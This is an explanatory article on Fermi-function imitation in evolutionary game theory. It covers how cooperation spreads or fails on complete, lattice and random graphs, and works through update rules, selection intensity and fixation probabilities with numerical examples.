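# Fermi-function imitation on social networks: how complete and random graphs shape learning in repeated games

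## What is Fermi imitation, and what is a network of players?

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which members play games with one another and strategies spread or die out according to the payoffs they earn. Fermi imitation is one of the most common rules for how a strategy passes from one player to another. A player compares its payoff with another player's and copies that player's strategy with a probability that rises along an S-shaped logistic curve as the other player's advantage grows. A player who earns far less than the other almost always copies, one who earns far more almost never does, and one who earns the same copies half the time.

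In early models, every player could meet every other player. Real people and animals meet only some members of their population, so later models put the players on a network that determines who plays whom and who can copy whom. In *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review for physicists, Szabó and Fáth (2007) concluded that games on such networks often show qualitatively different behavior from the same games in a population without structure.

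### The games

Most of the models use two-player games with two actions, cooperate and defect. Two cooperators each get R, the reward, and two defectors each get P, the punishment. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff.

In the **Prisoner's Dilemma**, T > R > P > S. The mathematician Albert Tucker's story of 1950 has two burglars in separate cells: if both stay silent each serves one year, if both confess each serves two, and if only one confesses that one goes free while the other serves three. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, and yet both would do better by staying silent. (For pairs who play repeatedly, modellers usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.)

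The **donation game** is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator gives up c to give the other player a larger benefit b. The payoffs are therefore R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. Defecting earns a player exactly c more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

In the **stag hunt**, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. The payoffs satisfy R > T > P > S, so each hunter does best by doing what the other does. Hunting the stag together gives the highest payoff, but hunting hare is safer.

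In the **snowdrift game**, two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a drift. If at least one shovels, both get home and receive a benefit b. If both shovel, they share the cost c. The payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P, so each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
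| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | defect | defect |
| Donation game (b = 3, c = 1) | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 | defect | defect |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | cooperate | defect |
| Snowdrift game (b = 3, c = 1) | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | defect | cooperate |

In Fermi imitation, players copy each other's strategies rather than their actions. An action is a single move, and a strategy is the rule that produces the moves. In a game that a pair plays only once, the two are nearly the same, because a strategy can only be "cooperate", "defect" or some chance of each. They can differ more when the same pair plays repeatedly. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move, so it produces steady cooperation against some opponents and steady defection against others. Two players can therefore make the same moves in every round while following different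 strategies.

### The network

A network, or graph, consists of nodes joined by links. Each node is a player, and linked players, called neighbours, play each other. A player's degree, k, is its number of neighbours, and the mean degree, z, is the average of k over the population.

In a complete graph, every player is linked to every other. With 100 players, each has a degree of 99 and the graph has 4,950 links. Theorists also call this a well-mixed population. A regular graph is a network where all players have the same degree, so the complete graph is regular, but most regular graphs of interest are sparse. The most common is the square lattice, where players sit on a grid and each has four neighbours (up, down, left, right), or eight if diagonals count. Modellers usually join opposite edges of the grid so that nobody sits on a border.

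In an Erdős–Rényi random graph, each pair of players is linked independently with the same probability q, so the mean degree in a population of N is q(N − 1). For 100 players and a mean degree of 4, q is about 0.04 and the graph has about 200 links. Degrees vary by chance. Roughly four in five players have between two and six neighbours, and on average one or two have none. A player without neighbours neither plays nor copies, so theorists often assume, as Szabó and Fáth do, that the graph is connected, meaning that a path of links joins every pair of players.

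Sparse networks also differ in how far apart their players are. The typical number of steps between two players grows with the square root of the population size N on a square lattice, but only with the logarithm of N on a random graph. If the population becomes a hundred times larger, this distance becomes ten times as long on the lattice but grows by about three steps on a random graph with mean degree 4.

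It matters that players keep the same partners, as well as that they have few of them. Szabó and Fáth note that if each player's z partners are redrawn at random at every step, a very large population behaves as if the graph were complete, because a player's partners at one step are unrelated to those at the next. The network of who plays whom can differ from the network of who copies whom, but most work uses one network for both.

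### One cycle of play and copying

*Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (2009) uses a version of the usual cycle to simulate 1,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start. Every linked pair plays one round, and each player adds up what it earned from all its neighbours. The simulation then randomly picks a player, i, and one of i's neighbours, j, as the model player. Player i compares their two totals and either copies j's strategy or keeps its own, while j's strategy stays the same. The cycle then repeats, and N such attempts make one generation.

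In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 on a square lattice, each player has four neighbours. Player i cooperates, as do three of its neighbours, but the fourth, j, defects. Player i earns 2 from each cooperator and loses 1 to j, for a total of 5. Player j has two cooperating neighbours, including i, and earns 3 from each, for a total of 6, which is 1 more than i. If i copies j and no one else switches, i's total rises to 9 in the next round, j's falls to 3, and i's three cooperating neighbours each earn 3 less. Copying therefore changes the payoffs that nearby players compare next.

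Copying cannot introduce a strategy that nobody holds, so once all players hold the same one, it changes nothing. Many models therefore add mutation. In *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (2022), the player whose turn it is to update draws a new strategy at random with a small probability, and otherwise looks at a role model.

### The Fermi function

The Fermi function turns the payoff gap into the probability p that player i copies player j:

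p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(πj − πi)))

Here πi and πj are the two players' payoffs, and β is the selection intensity, which sets how strongly payoff differences affect copying. For the payoff gap of 1 in the example, p is about 0.525 at β = 0.1, 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99995 at β = 10. At β = 0, p is one half for every gap, so players copy at random.

The curve never reaches 0 or 1, so players sometimes copy a neighbour who earns less. If j had been picked at random to revise, with i as the model, the payoff gap would have been −1 and the probability of copying 1 − p, which is about 0.475 at β = 0.1, 0.27 at β = 1, and 1 in 22,000 at β = 10. Dividing p by 1 − p gives exp(β(πj − πi)), so each extra unit in the payoff gap multiplies the odds in favour of the better earner by e^β.

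Many authors write the noise as K = 1/β, so K = 0.1 means β = 10. Either value means little without the scale of the payoffs. A gap of 10 at β = 0.1 gives the same imitation probability, 0.73, as a gap of 1 at β = 1. Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Pairwise comparison and selection temperature in evolutionary game dynamics*, explain that in a well-mixed population, adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing, while multiplying every payoff by a constant is equivalent to changing β. Under weak selection, when β times the gap is far below 1, the curve is almost a straight line and p is close to 1/2 + β(πj − πi)/4.

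### Where the rule came from

The name comes from physics, where the Fermi–Dirac distribution gives the probability that an electron occupies a state of a given energy. In 1963 the physicist Roy Glauber used the same curve in a model of a magnet whose atoms flip direction at random, but are more likely to flip when doing so lowers the energy. Flips that raise the energy happen more often at higher temperatures. In the game models, β acts as an inverse temperature, so players copy almost at random when β is small (high temperature) and follow payoffs strictly when it is large (low temperature).

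The economist Lawrence Blume applied this machinery to games in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (1993). The choice rule is older. In *Population Games* (1995), Blume traces its history in psychology and economics back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. Blume's players live on a lattice, interact directly with a few neighbours, and reconsider their moves at random moments. In *How Noise Matters* (1994), he explains that the log of the odds of choosing one action over another is proportional to the difference in payoff, which again gives the logistic curve.

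Players in Blume's model instead compare what each of their own actions would earn against their neighbours' present moves, so the rule is a noisy best response rather than imitation. In the example above, player i would earn 9 by defecting and 5 by cooperating, so at β = 1 it defects with probability 0.98 under Blume's rule, compared with 0.73 under the copying rule. In a one-shot donation game, Blume's comparison always favours defection, by c for every neighbour. The copying rule can favour cooperation because a player judges a strategy by what it earned a neighbour, whose own neighbours may behave differently. For example, a defector with one cooperating and three defecting neighbours earns 3. If the cooperator's other three neighbours all cooperate, the cooperator earns 5. At β = 1, the defector copies the cooperator with probability 0.88 when it compares their payoffs, even though it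 would earn −1 by cooperating itself.

The copying version of the Fermi rule for networks comes from Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*. In earlier lattice models, players always adopted the strategy of the highest earner among their neighbours and themselves. Szabó and Tőke instead had a random player look at one random neighbour and copy with the Fermi probability, and they described K as noise that permits "irrational choices". Each player also played a round against itself, a feature that many later models dropped. They found that cooperators and defectors could coexist over a range of temptations to defect. They chose the rule partly because it suited an approximation method from statistical physics that they wanted to use, and did not base it on observations of how people copy.

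The name "pairwise comparison" comes from Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. They used the rule in a well-mixed population and derived a short formula for the chance that one strategy takes over. The rule was appealing partly because a single parameter adjusts it from random drift to strict imitation of the better earner. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) still describes it as a common way to model evolution in a population.

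### Learning or reproduction

The formula is compatible with different interpretations of "copying". In the social-learning interpretation, the players are people, payoff is success, a link means that one person can see how another is doing, and mutation is a person trying something new. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025) uses this interpretation and sets β = 1, in line with earlier work and with behavioural experiments on humans.

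In the biological interpretation, payoff is fitness, and a strategy spreads when an organism's offspring replaces another organism. Traulsen and colleagues describe their process this way. A link shows where an organism's offspring can go, and mutation is an error in inheritance. Weak selection also makes more sense in this interpretation, because any one game usually has only a small effect on how many descendants an organism has.

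The Moran process, the standard model in biology, picks an individual to reproduce with a probability proportional to its fitness, and the offspring replaces a random individual. Fitness cannot be negative in this process, which is awkward for games such as the donation game, where a cooperator can lose c. The Fermi function, by contrast, accepts any payoffs. In *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*, McAvoy and Hauert (2015) classify Moran-type birth-and-death rules as genetic processes and pairwise comparison as a cultural one.

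Traulsen and colleagues showed that, under weak selection in a well-mixed population, a strategy has the same chance of taking over under imitation as under reproduction in proportion to fitness. Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2015) object that modellers often treat the two rules as interchangeable well beyond such cases. A theorem about organisms that reproduce in proportion to fitness is therefore weak evidence about people who copy their neighbours, unless somebody has checked that it also holds for imitation.

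## Which settings of the copying rule change the outcome?

The Fermi function gives the probability that a player copies a model player, given both players' payoffs. Modellers separately choose who the model player is, how the payoffs add up, how large β is and when players may switch, often without comment. In *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025), 40,000 players on a square lattice switch one at a time. In *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* (2026), about 1,000 players on random graphs all switch at once. In both papers, β is 10 and the model player is a randomly picked neighbour.

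### Whom a player looks at

In most models, a player considers copying one random neighbour, but in some it considers the neighbour with the highest payoff. The difference matters most on a complete graph, where all players are neighbours.

Suppose one of 100 players has an averaged payoff 1.03 higher than anyone else's. At β = 1, a player who compares itself with this leader copies it with probability 0.74. If every player compares itself with the best earner it can see, about 73 of the other 99 copy the leader in one round on a complete graph. On a sparse graph where the leader has six neighbours, only those six can see it, and about four of them copy it.

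If players look at a random neighbour instead, each of the 99 other players on the complete graph picks the leader with probability 1/99, so the expected number of copies is 0.74. The expected number is the same on a regular graph of degree 6, where each of the leader's six neighbours picks the leader with probability 1/6. So in that first round, the complete graph spreads the leader's strategy faster only if players look for the best earner.

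Choosing the highest earner as a possible model to copy can help or harm cooperation. On a complete graph in the donation game, the highest earner is always a defector, so this choice only speeds up the loss of cooperation. Wang and Perc (2010) found in *Aspiring to the fittest and promotion of cooperation* that it can help cooperation on a sparse network. Their players pick a neighbour with a probability proportional to exp(wπ), where π is the neighbour's payoff, and then apply the Fermi function with β = 10. The pick is random at w = 0 and increasingly favours the highest earner as w grows.

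On a square lattice with w = 0, cooperators survived when the benefit was about 46 times the cost but died out when it was 34 times the cost. At w = 4 and a benefit of 34 times the cost, they ended up as more than 80% of the population. The ratio of cost to benefit minus cost at which cooperators died out was about ten times higher at w = 4 than at w = 0. As w grew further, it levelled off at 0.35, where the benefit is about four times the cost. With higher w, cooperators did worse at first, because the early best earners were defectors and players sought them out to copy. The defectors then ran short of cooperators to exploit. In the remaining clusters of cooperators, a player's best-earning neighbour was nearly always another cooperator, so the clusters grew. Wang and Perc found the same trend on random regular graphs and on networks with a few very well-connected players, though they tested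 those only up to w = 1.

Players can also consult several others before copying. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026) covers networks whose links join whole groups, and describes each copying rule by how many of their groups players sample and how many members they consult in each.

Another option is to copy the strategy that earned a neighbour its highest payoff in any past round. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a defector surrounded by cooperators earns 3 per game, the highest possible payoff. Its neighbours may keep copying defection because of that payoff, even when everyone defects and earns nothing. Memory also allows a strategy to return after every player has dropped it, which is impossible when players copy only current strategies.

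### Summed or averaged payoff

In the same donation game on a complete graph of 100 players, a cooperator pays 1 in each of its 99 games. It also has one fewer cooperating partner than a defector, so it receives 3 less. The defector's total is therefore 99 + 3 = 102 higher, however many cooperators there are. Averaged over the 99 games, the lead is 1.03. The table shows how these two leads affect the probability that a cooperator copies a defector it compares itself with.

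| β | Summed payoff (gap 102) | Averaged payoff (gap 1.03) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.503 |
| 0.1 | 0.99996 | 0.53 |
| 1 | practically 1 | 0.74 |
| 10 | practically 1 | 0.99997 |

On a regular graph, summing payoffs is the same as averaging them and multiplying β by the degree. Summing therefore makes selection stronger on denser networks. Going from a lattice of degree 4 to a complete graph of 100 players at the same β makes selection about 25 times stronger, so any difference in results could come from the number of links, the strength of selection, or both. Averaging the payoffs, or dividing β by the degree, removes the problem.

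When players have different numbers of neighbours, the choice between total and average payoffs can change which player scores higher. For example, a cooperator might have ten neighbours, nine cooperators and one defector, while that defector has four neighbours, all cooperators. The cooperator's total payoff is 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and the defector's is 4 × 3 = 12, so at β = 1 the defector copies the cooperator with probability 0.993. With payoffs averaged over neighbours, the cooperator has 1.7 and the defector 3, and the probability falls to 0.21.

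Adding a constant to every payoff now matters, because players with more neighbours receive it more often. Subtracting 1 from every payoff, for example, lowers the cooperator's total to 7 and the defector's to 8, so the defector moves ahead although the game is still the same Prisoner's Dilemma.

Simulations show the same sensitivity. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) run a Prisoner's Dilemma with 10,000 players on a network where a few players have very many links, in *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules*, a chapter of their textbook. The probability of copying rises in proportion to the payoff gap. Nearly everyone ends up cooperating when each player's payoffs are summed, but cooperation quickly collapses when they are averaged. Cooperation also falls markedly if payoffs are summed but each player's payoff in every game is reduced by 0.25.

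Those are single illustrative runs. Antonioni and Tomassini (2012), in *Cooperation on social networks and its robustness*, averaged 100 runs for each of many games, on networks of 4,000 players built to resemble real social networks, with a mean degree of 8. Players again copied in proportion to the payoff gap. As payoffs were changed gradually from summed to averaged, the share of cooperators across the Prisoner's Dilemmas they tried fell from about 0.14 to zero. They did not repeat this comparison with the Fermi function, but the reversal in the example above does not depend on the shape of the copying curve.

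Neither total nor average payoff is the right measure in every case. The total is natural when payoff stands for income or offspring, but a person judging how well a strategy works may care more about the average per encounter. Antonioni and Tomassini suspect that real situations lie between the two, since links take effort to maintain and people use each link less as they gain more of them.

### How large β is

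Many simulations use β = 10. At that value, a player has a 99.3% chance of copying someone whose payoff is 0.5 higher, so chance plays a large role only when the payoff gap is much smaller.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, ran the Fermi rule with β at 10, 1 and 0.1 on a lattice of degree 8, with summed payoffs and a wide range of two-player games. As β fell, the results moved towards those of a population without structure. Antonioni and Tomassini tested β as low as 0.01 on their social networks and found that cooperation tended to fall as copying became more random. A result at one value of β is therefore weak evidence about results at another, especially if the payoffs are also on a different scale.

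### All at once or one at a time

In synchronous updating, all players compare payoffs from the same round and then switch together, so two neighbours can swap strategies. This can't happen in asynchronous updating, where players switch one at a time and each compares the payoffs that result from the previous switch.

Timing also changes how many players copy the leader in a generation. In the complete-graph example, about 73 players copy the leader when everyone updates together. If 100 attempts instead happen one after another, each by a randomly drawn player, about 37 players never get a turn, and the expected number of copiers is about 52, provided the lead stays at 1.03.

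Early lattice models raised the concern that timing could decide the final outcome. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May showed that cooperators could survive on a lattice when everyone copied the best earner nearby at the same time. A year later, Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance let players switch one at a time, and cooperation vanished for one value of the temptation to defect.

Roca and colleagues compared synchronous and asynchronous updating on 1,681 games, with 100 runs of 10,000 players for each. Under proportional imitation, which the next part defines, the two gave virtually identical results, and even followed the same course over time when each time step covered the same number of updates. When players copied the best earner, timing mattered mainly in one corner of the snowdrift games, which includes Huberman and Glance's game.

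In the available comparisons, timing matters little under the Fermi rule. *Coevolution of synchronization and cooperation in costly networked interactions* (2016) reports nearly the same levels of cooperation on three types of network whether players update simultaneously or in turn, and Antonioni and Tomassini found the same on the networks they tested. This is probably because chance already keeps Fermi players from moving in step. Copying the best earner involves no chance, so simultaneous updates can produce patterns that turn-taking breaks up.

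Szabó and Fáth suggest choosing the updating method according to the population being modeled. Synchronous updating suits organisms with distinct generations or seasons, and one-at-a-time updating suits people who reconsider independently.

### Rival rules

Modellers often replace the Fermi function with one of three other rules.

In proportional imitation, also known as the replicator rule, a player looks at one random neighbour and may copy it only if it earns more. The probability of copying is the payoff gap divided by the largest gap possible. In a very large well-mixed population, this rule leads to the replicator equation, the standard equation for how the shares of strategies change over time.

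In unconditional imitation, the rule used in the early lattice models, a player copies its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earns more than the player does. The Fermi rule becomes unconditional imitation if players always compare themselves with their highest-earning neighbour and β is very large.

In death-birth updating, a random player dies and the offspring of one of its neighbours takes its place. Each neighbour's chance of being chosen is proportional to its fitness, which is usually its payoff plus a constant that prevents negative values. Roca and colleagues use a related version in which the player's own strategy can also be chosen.

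The lattice example from the previous section shows how much the rules differ. Player i cooperates and earns 5, while its neighbour j defects and earns 6. Suppose i's other three neighbours also cooperate and earn 5. The fitness column adds 4 to every payoff because the lowest possible total payoff on this lattice is −4.

| Rule | Whom player i looks at | Chance that i becomes a defector in one update | Can a player copy someone who earns less? |
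|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi, β = 1 | one random neighbour | 0.18 | yes, at any payoff gap |
| Proportional imitation | one random neighbour | 0.016 | no |
| Unconditional imitation | all neighbours | 1 | no |
| Death-birth | all neighbours, in competition | 0.27 | yes, unless that neighbour's fitness is zero |

Only the Fermi rule gives every neighbour some chance of being copied, however low its payoff. Under death-birth updating with this fitness scale, a cooperator surrounded by four defectors has a payoff of −4 and a fitness of zero, so it never passes on its strategy.

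Multiplying every payoff by ten does not change proportional or unconditional imitation, because proportional imitation divides the payoff difference by its largest possible value and unconditional imitation uses only the ranking of payoffs. Under the Fermi rule, it has the same effect as multiplying β by ten.

Copying rules that give different probabilities in a single update can still lead to similar final outcomes. Buesser and Tomassini (2012), in *Evolution of Cooperation on Spatially Embedded Networks*, state that the Fermi rule with β between 1 and 10 gives roughly the same results as proportional imitation, and Roca and colleagues found the two quite similar at β = 10. In the comparison by Roca and colleagues, unconditional imitation was the only rule under which lattices clearly promoted cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

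Modellers can easily mistake the effect of a copying rule for the effect of a game. Nowak and May found that a lattice helps cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a later study found the same for a game equivalent to the snowdrift game. In 2004, Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported that a lattice often hurts cooperators in the snowdrift game and attributed this to the game's payoffs. But they had used proportional imitation, while the two earlier studies had used unconditional imitation.

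When Roca and colleagues ran both games under unconditional and proportional imitation, the two games behaved alike under the same rule. With R = 1 and P = 0, the lattice helped cooperators up to a temptation of about 1.7 under unconditional imitation, but only up to about 1.15 under proportional imitation. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review by the same three authors, concludes that the choice of rule may make no difference on a complete graph but is crucial in a structured population.

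An earlier comparison by Hauert concluded that the effect of lattices was almost independent of the copying rule. Roca and colleagues attribute the conflict with their own results to the length of the simulations. Hauert ran about 2,600 players for 48 steps, but Roca and colleagues found that populations of that size need well over 1,000 steps to settle. If a simulation stops too early, a slow rule can seem to lead to a different outcome, or a real difference can be missed.

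Mixing two copying rules can also produce more cooperation than using either rule alone. In *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (2009), players sometimes use unconditional imitation and sometimes proportional imitation. Cooperation peaked at one mixture when all players updated at once, but stayed high over a wide range of mixtures when they updated one at a time.

### When selection is weak

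On a complete graph, many of these differences disappear as β becomes small. Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, proved this for games with two strategies. They allowed the probability of copying to be any smooth function g of β times the payoff gap, as long as it never falls when the gap grows and is above zero when the gap is zero. If one player out of N holds a new strategy, the probability φ that everyone ends up with it is approximately

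φ ≈ 1/N + C₁β + C₂β²

Here 1/N is the probability under purely random copying. C₁ and C₂ depend on the game, the population size and only one property of the copying rule, the number 2g′(0)/g(0). This is twice the slope of the copying curve at a payoff gap of zero, divided by the probability of copying someone with an equal payoff. C₁ is proportional to this number and C₂ to its square. The number is 1 for the Fermi function, so a rule for which it is 2 gives the same φ as the Fermi function at twice the β, except for terms of order β³ and higher.

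The speed of the process does not match in the same way. Suppose players are reluctant to change and copy with probability 1/(1 + exp(3 − β × gap)). They copy an equally successful player about 5% of the time instead of 50%, but their number is 1.9, so φ behaves as if β were nearly doubled. When a new strategy takes over by chance at β = 0 in a population of 100, it takes about 200 generations on average under the Fermi rule and about 2,100 among the reluctant players.

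The theorem does not cover proportional imitation, because players using that rule never copy someone with the same payoff. In a well-mixed donation game under this rule, a lone defector always takes over and a lone cooperator always disappears, however small β is. The Moran process generally matches the Fermi rule only in the C₁ term, but the two give the same φ at every β if fitness is an exponential function of payoff.

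The approximation needs N times β to be far below 1, a stricter condition than near-random copying in each comparison. For 100 players with averaged payoffs, β must be far below 0.01, so the theorem does not cover simulations at β = 1 or 10. It also does not cover games with three or more strategies. Wu and colleagues cite a study where the Fermi rule and the Moran process differed considerably in three-strategy games, even under weak selection.

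The proof also assumes a well-mixed population, where anyone can meet anyone and the order of births and deaths makes no difference. On a network, the order can change the result even under weak selection. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, selection may favour cooperators when a random individual dies first and its neighbours compete for the empty place, but never when a birth comes first and the offspring replaces a random neighbour.

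## What happens when every player can copy every other?

On a complete graph with two strategies, the number of cooperators, j, fully describes the population, no matter which players cooperate. If players update one at a time, each attempt changes j by at most one. Theorists can solve this process exactly, so they usually use it as the baseline for results on other networks.

### From one copy to a takeover

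The number of cooperators rises by one when the revising player is a defector, the model player is a cooperator, and the defector copies. It falls by one when the roles are reversed. The probabilities of these two events in one update attempt are

T+ = (j/N) × ((N − j)/N) × 1/(1 + exp(−β(πC − πD)))

T− = (j/N) × ((N − j)/N) × 1/(1 + exp(+β(πC − πD)))

where πC and πD are the payoffs of a cooperator and a defector. The first two factors are the same in both lines, because drawing a defector and then a cooperator is as likely as drawing them in the opposite order. They cancel when one probability is divided by the other, and what remains simplifies to

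T−/T+ = exp(−β(πC − πD))

The chance that one strategy takes over follows from this ratio. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive it as follows. Let φ(j) be the probability that everyone ends up cooperating, starting from j cooperators. Then φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1, since copying can't bring back a lost strategy. From any other j, the next attempt leads to j − 1, j or j + 1, so φ(j) is the average of φ at those three points, weighted by their probabilities. Rearranging gives

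φ(j + 1) − φ(j) = γ(j) × (φ(j) − φ(j − 1)), with γ(j) = T−/T+ at j cooperators

Each extra cooperator at the start therefore adds γ(j) times as much to the chance of a takeover as the one before. All these steps must add up to 1, which fixes their size:

φ(k) = [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)···γ(k − 1)] / [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)···γ(N − 1)]

At β = 0, every γ is 1 and φ(k) is k/N, the initial share of cooperators. The general formula for φ(k) holds for any rule that changes j by at most one. With the Fermi function, each γ is an exponential of a payoff gap, so a product of γ's is easy to compute by adding up the gaps. The formula also works for two strategies in a repeated game, with their average payoffs against each other in place of R, S, T and P.

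### Very large populations

In a large population, it is easier to follow x, the share of cooperators. Its expected change per generation is T+ − T−, which works out to

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(β(πC − πD)/2)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. The payoffs have to be averages because the gap between summed payoffs would grow with N.

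In a population of N players with a fraction x cooperating, chance typically changes that fraction by about √(x(1 − x)/N) per generation. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and β = 0.1, selection lowers cooperation by about 1.3 percentage points per generation when half the players cooperate. With 100 players, the random change is about 5 points, so cooperation may well rise for a while. With 10,000 players, it is only 0.5 points, so selection has the larger effect.

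When β times the gap is small, tanh(β(πC − πD)/2) is nearly β(πC − πD)/2, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = (β/2) x(1 − x)(πC − πD)

This is the replicator equation, usually written dx/dt = x(πC − π̄), where π̄ is the population's average payoff. Because πC − π̄ equals (1 − x)(πC − πD), the two forms differ only by the factor β/2, which sets the speed.

Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, tested how large a population must be for the replicator equation to hold. They simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the probability of copying was linear in the payoff gap, as the Fermi function nearly is under weak selection. The difference between the average simulated share of defectors and the replicator prediction shrank in proportion to 1/N, where N is the population size.

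At larger β, the Fermi rule and the replicator equation differ in speed. With β = 10 and a payoff gap of 1, the replicator equation with the factor β/2 gives a change five times as fast as the tanh equation, because tanh can't exceed 1. For two strategies in a very large population, both equations still give the same direction of change and the same stopping points, since tanh always has the same sign as the gap. With three or more strategies, some shares may speed up relative to others, so the population can follow a different path. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010), which studies repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, notes that the Fermi rule gives the replicator equation only to first order in β.

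Random payoff shocks affect Fermi imitation differently from other rules. In *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) let payoffs vary from one generation to the next, with the same shock hitting everyone. In one of their games, with R = 1, S = −1, T = 8 and P = 0, defectors take over when there are no shocks. Under a birth-death rule, moderate shocks make a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors possible, and stronger shocks make it the only outcome. The shocks have no such effect under pairwise comparison, which uses the Fermi function. The Fermi curve is symmetric around a payoff gap of zero, so a lucky shock and an equally large unlucky one cancel out to the order that matters under weak selection.

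### Three games with twenty players

In their 2006 paper, Traulsen and colleagues applied the fixation formula to three games, with N = 20 and summed payoffs. Each game uses the payoffs 1 to 4 in a different order. They simulated each case 10,000 times, and the results matched the theory.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2. With j cooperators, a cooperator earns 3(j − 1) + (20 − j) and a defector earns 4j + 2(19 − j). The difference is −21 at every j, so γ is always exp(21β) and the sums in the formula become geometric series:

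φ(k) = (exp(21βk) − 1) / (exp(21βN) − 1)

At β = 0.01, a single cooperator takes over with probability about 0.0036, against 0.05 under random copying. Ten cooperators take over with probability about 0.11, against 0.5. Each decision to copy is still close to random, since a cooperator who meets a defector copies it with probability 0.55. But this small bias accumulates over the many steps to fixation, so a lone defector is about 54 times as likely to take over as a lone cooperator. At β = 0.1, ten cooperators take over with probability below one in a billion.

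The table gives the chance that all 20 players end up cooperating, computed from the same formula.

| Game | β | 5 cooperators at the start | 10 cooperators | 15 cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.1 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.00003 |
| Stag hunt | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
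| Stag hunt | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Snowdrift game | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Snowdrift game | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In the stag hunt (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 1), the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors is 2j − 22, where j is the number of cooperators. Cooperators therefore earn less than defectors when there are fewer than 11 of them and more when there are more than 11. Under the replicator equation, the starting share of cooperators decides the outcome. In a population of 20, the starting share only makes one outcome more likely, and its influence grows with β. With 15 cooperators at the start, cooperation takes over 78% of the time at β = 0.01 and 96% at β = 0.1.

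Under weak selection, the position of the threshold also determines whether a newcomer is more likely to take over than it would be by chance. Traulsen and Hauert explain that in a large population playing a game like the stag hunt, a single cooperator has a better than 1/N chance of taking over if the threshold lies below one third cooperators (the "1/3 rule"), because a spreading strategy plays, on average over an invasion, a third of its games against its own kind. In this stag hunt, the threshold is near one half, so neither strategy invades easily. At β = 0.01, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.022 and a lone defector with probability 0.033, both below the 0.05 expected by chance.

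The snowdrift game (T = 4, R = 3, S = 2, P = 1) conflicts most with the replicator equation, which predicts that cooperators and defectors will coexist in equal shares. A finite population without mutation must end with everyone holding the same strategy. With j cooperators among 20 players, a cooperator earns 18 − 2j more than a defector, so cooperation tends to spread when j is below 9 and shrink when j is above 9. The population therefore stays near 9 cooperators until a run of chance events carries it to 0 or 20.

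Once the population reaches its resting point of 9 cooperators, the starting point hardly matters, so the fixation probability has a plateau. With 5 to 15 initial cooperators, the chance that cooperation wins is about 15% at β = 0.05 and about 2% at β = 0.1. Defection usually wins because the resting point is 9 steps from 0 cooperators and 11 steps from 20. A larger β makes both ends harder to reach, especially the farther one. The replicator equation still describes well what an observer would see in a large population, because the time to fixation grows exponentially with N.

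### When players also experiment

Mutation keeps both strategies in play, so the natural measure becomes the average share of each over a long time. For games with two strategies on a complete graph, Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, proved that cooperators are more common than defectors exactly when

R(N − 2) + SN > TN + P(N − 2)

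This assumes that mutations to either strategy are equally likely. The condition does not contain β or the mutation rate, so changing them can alter the size of the majority but not which strategy has it.

The proof uses symmetry. If the two sides are equal, the payoff gap with j cooperators is the negative of the gap with N − j cooperators. Swapping the names of the strategies then leaves the process unchanged, so each has an average share of one half. Raising R or S from there increases the cooperators' share, and raising T or P reduces it. The proof requires payoffs that add up across games and a copying rule that depends only on payoff differences. The Fermi rule meets the second requirement at every β, but the standard Moran process does so only under weak selection.

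The terms with N − 2 arise because a cooperator has one fewer cooperating partner than a defector, a difference that can matter in small groups. In a snowdrift game with R = 10, S = 3, T = 11 and P = 1, cooperators are the majority in populations of 19 or more, and defectors are the majority in populations of 17 or fewer.

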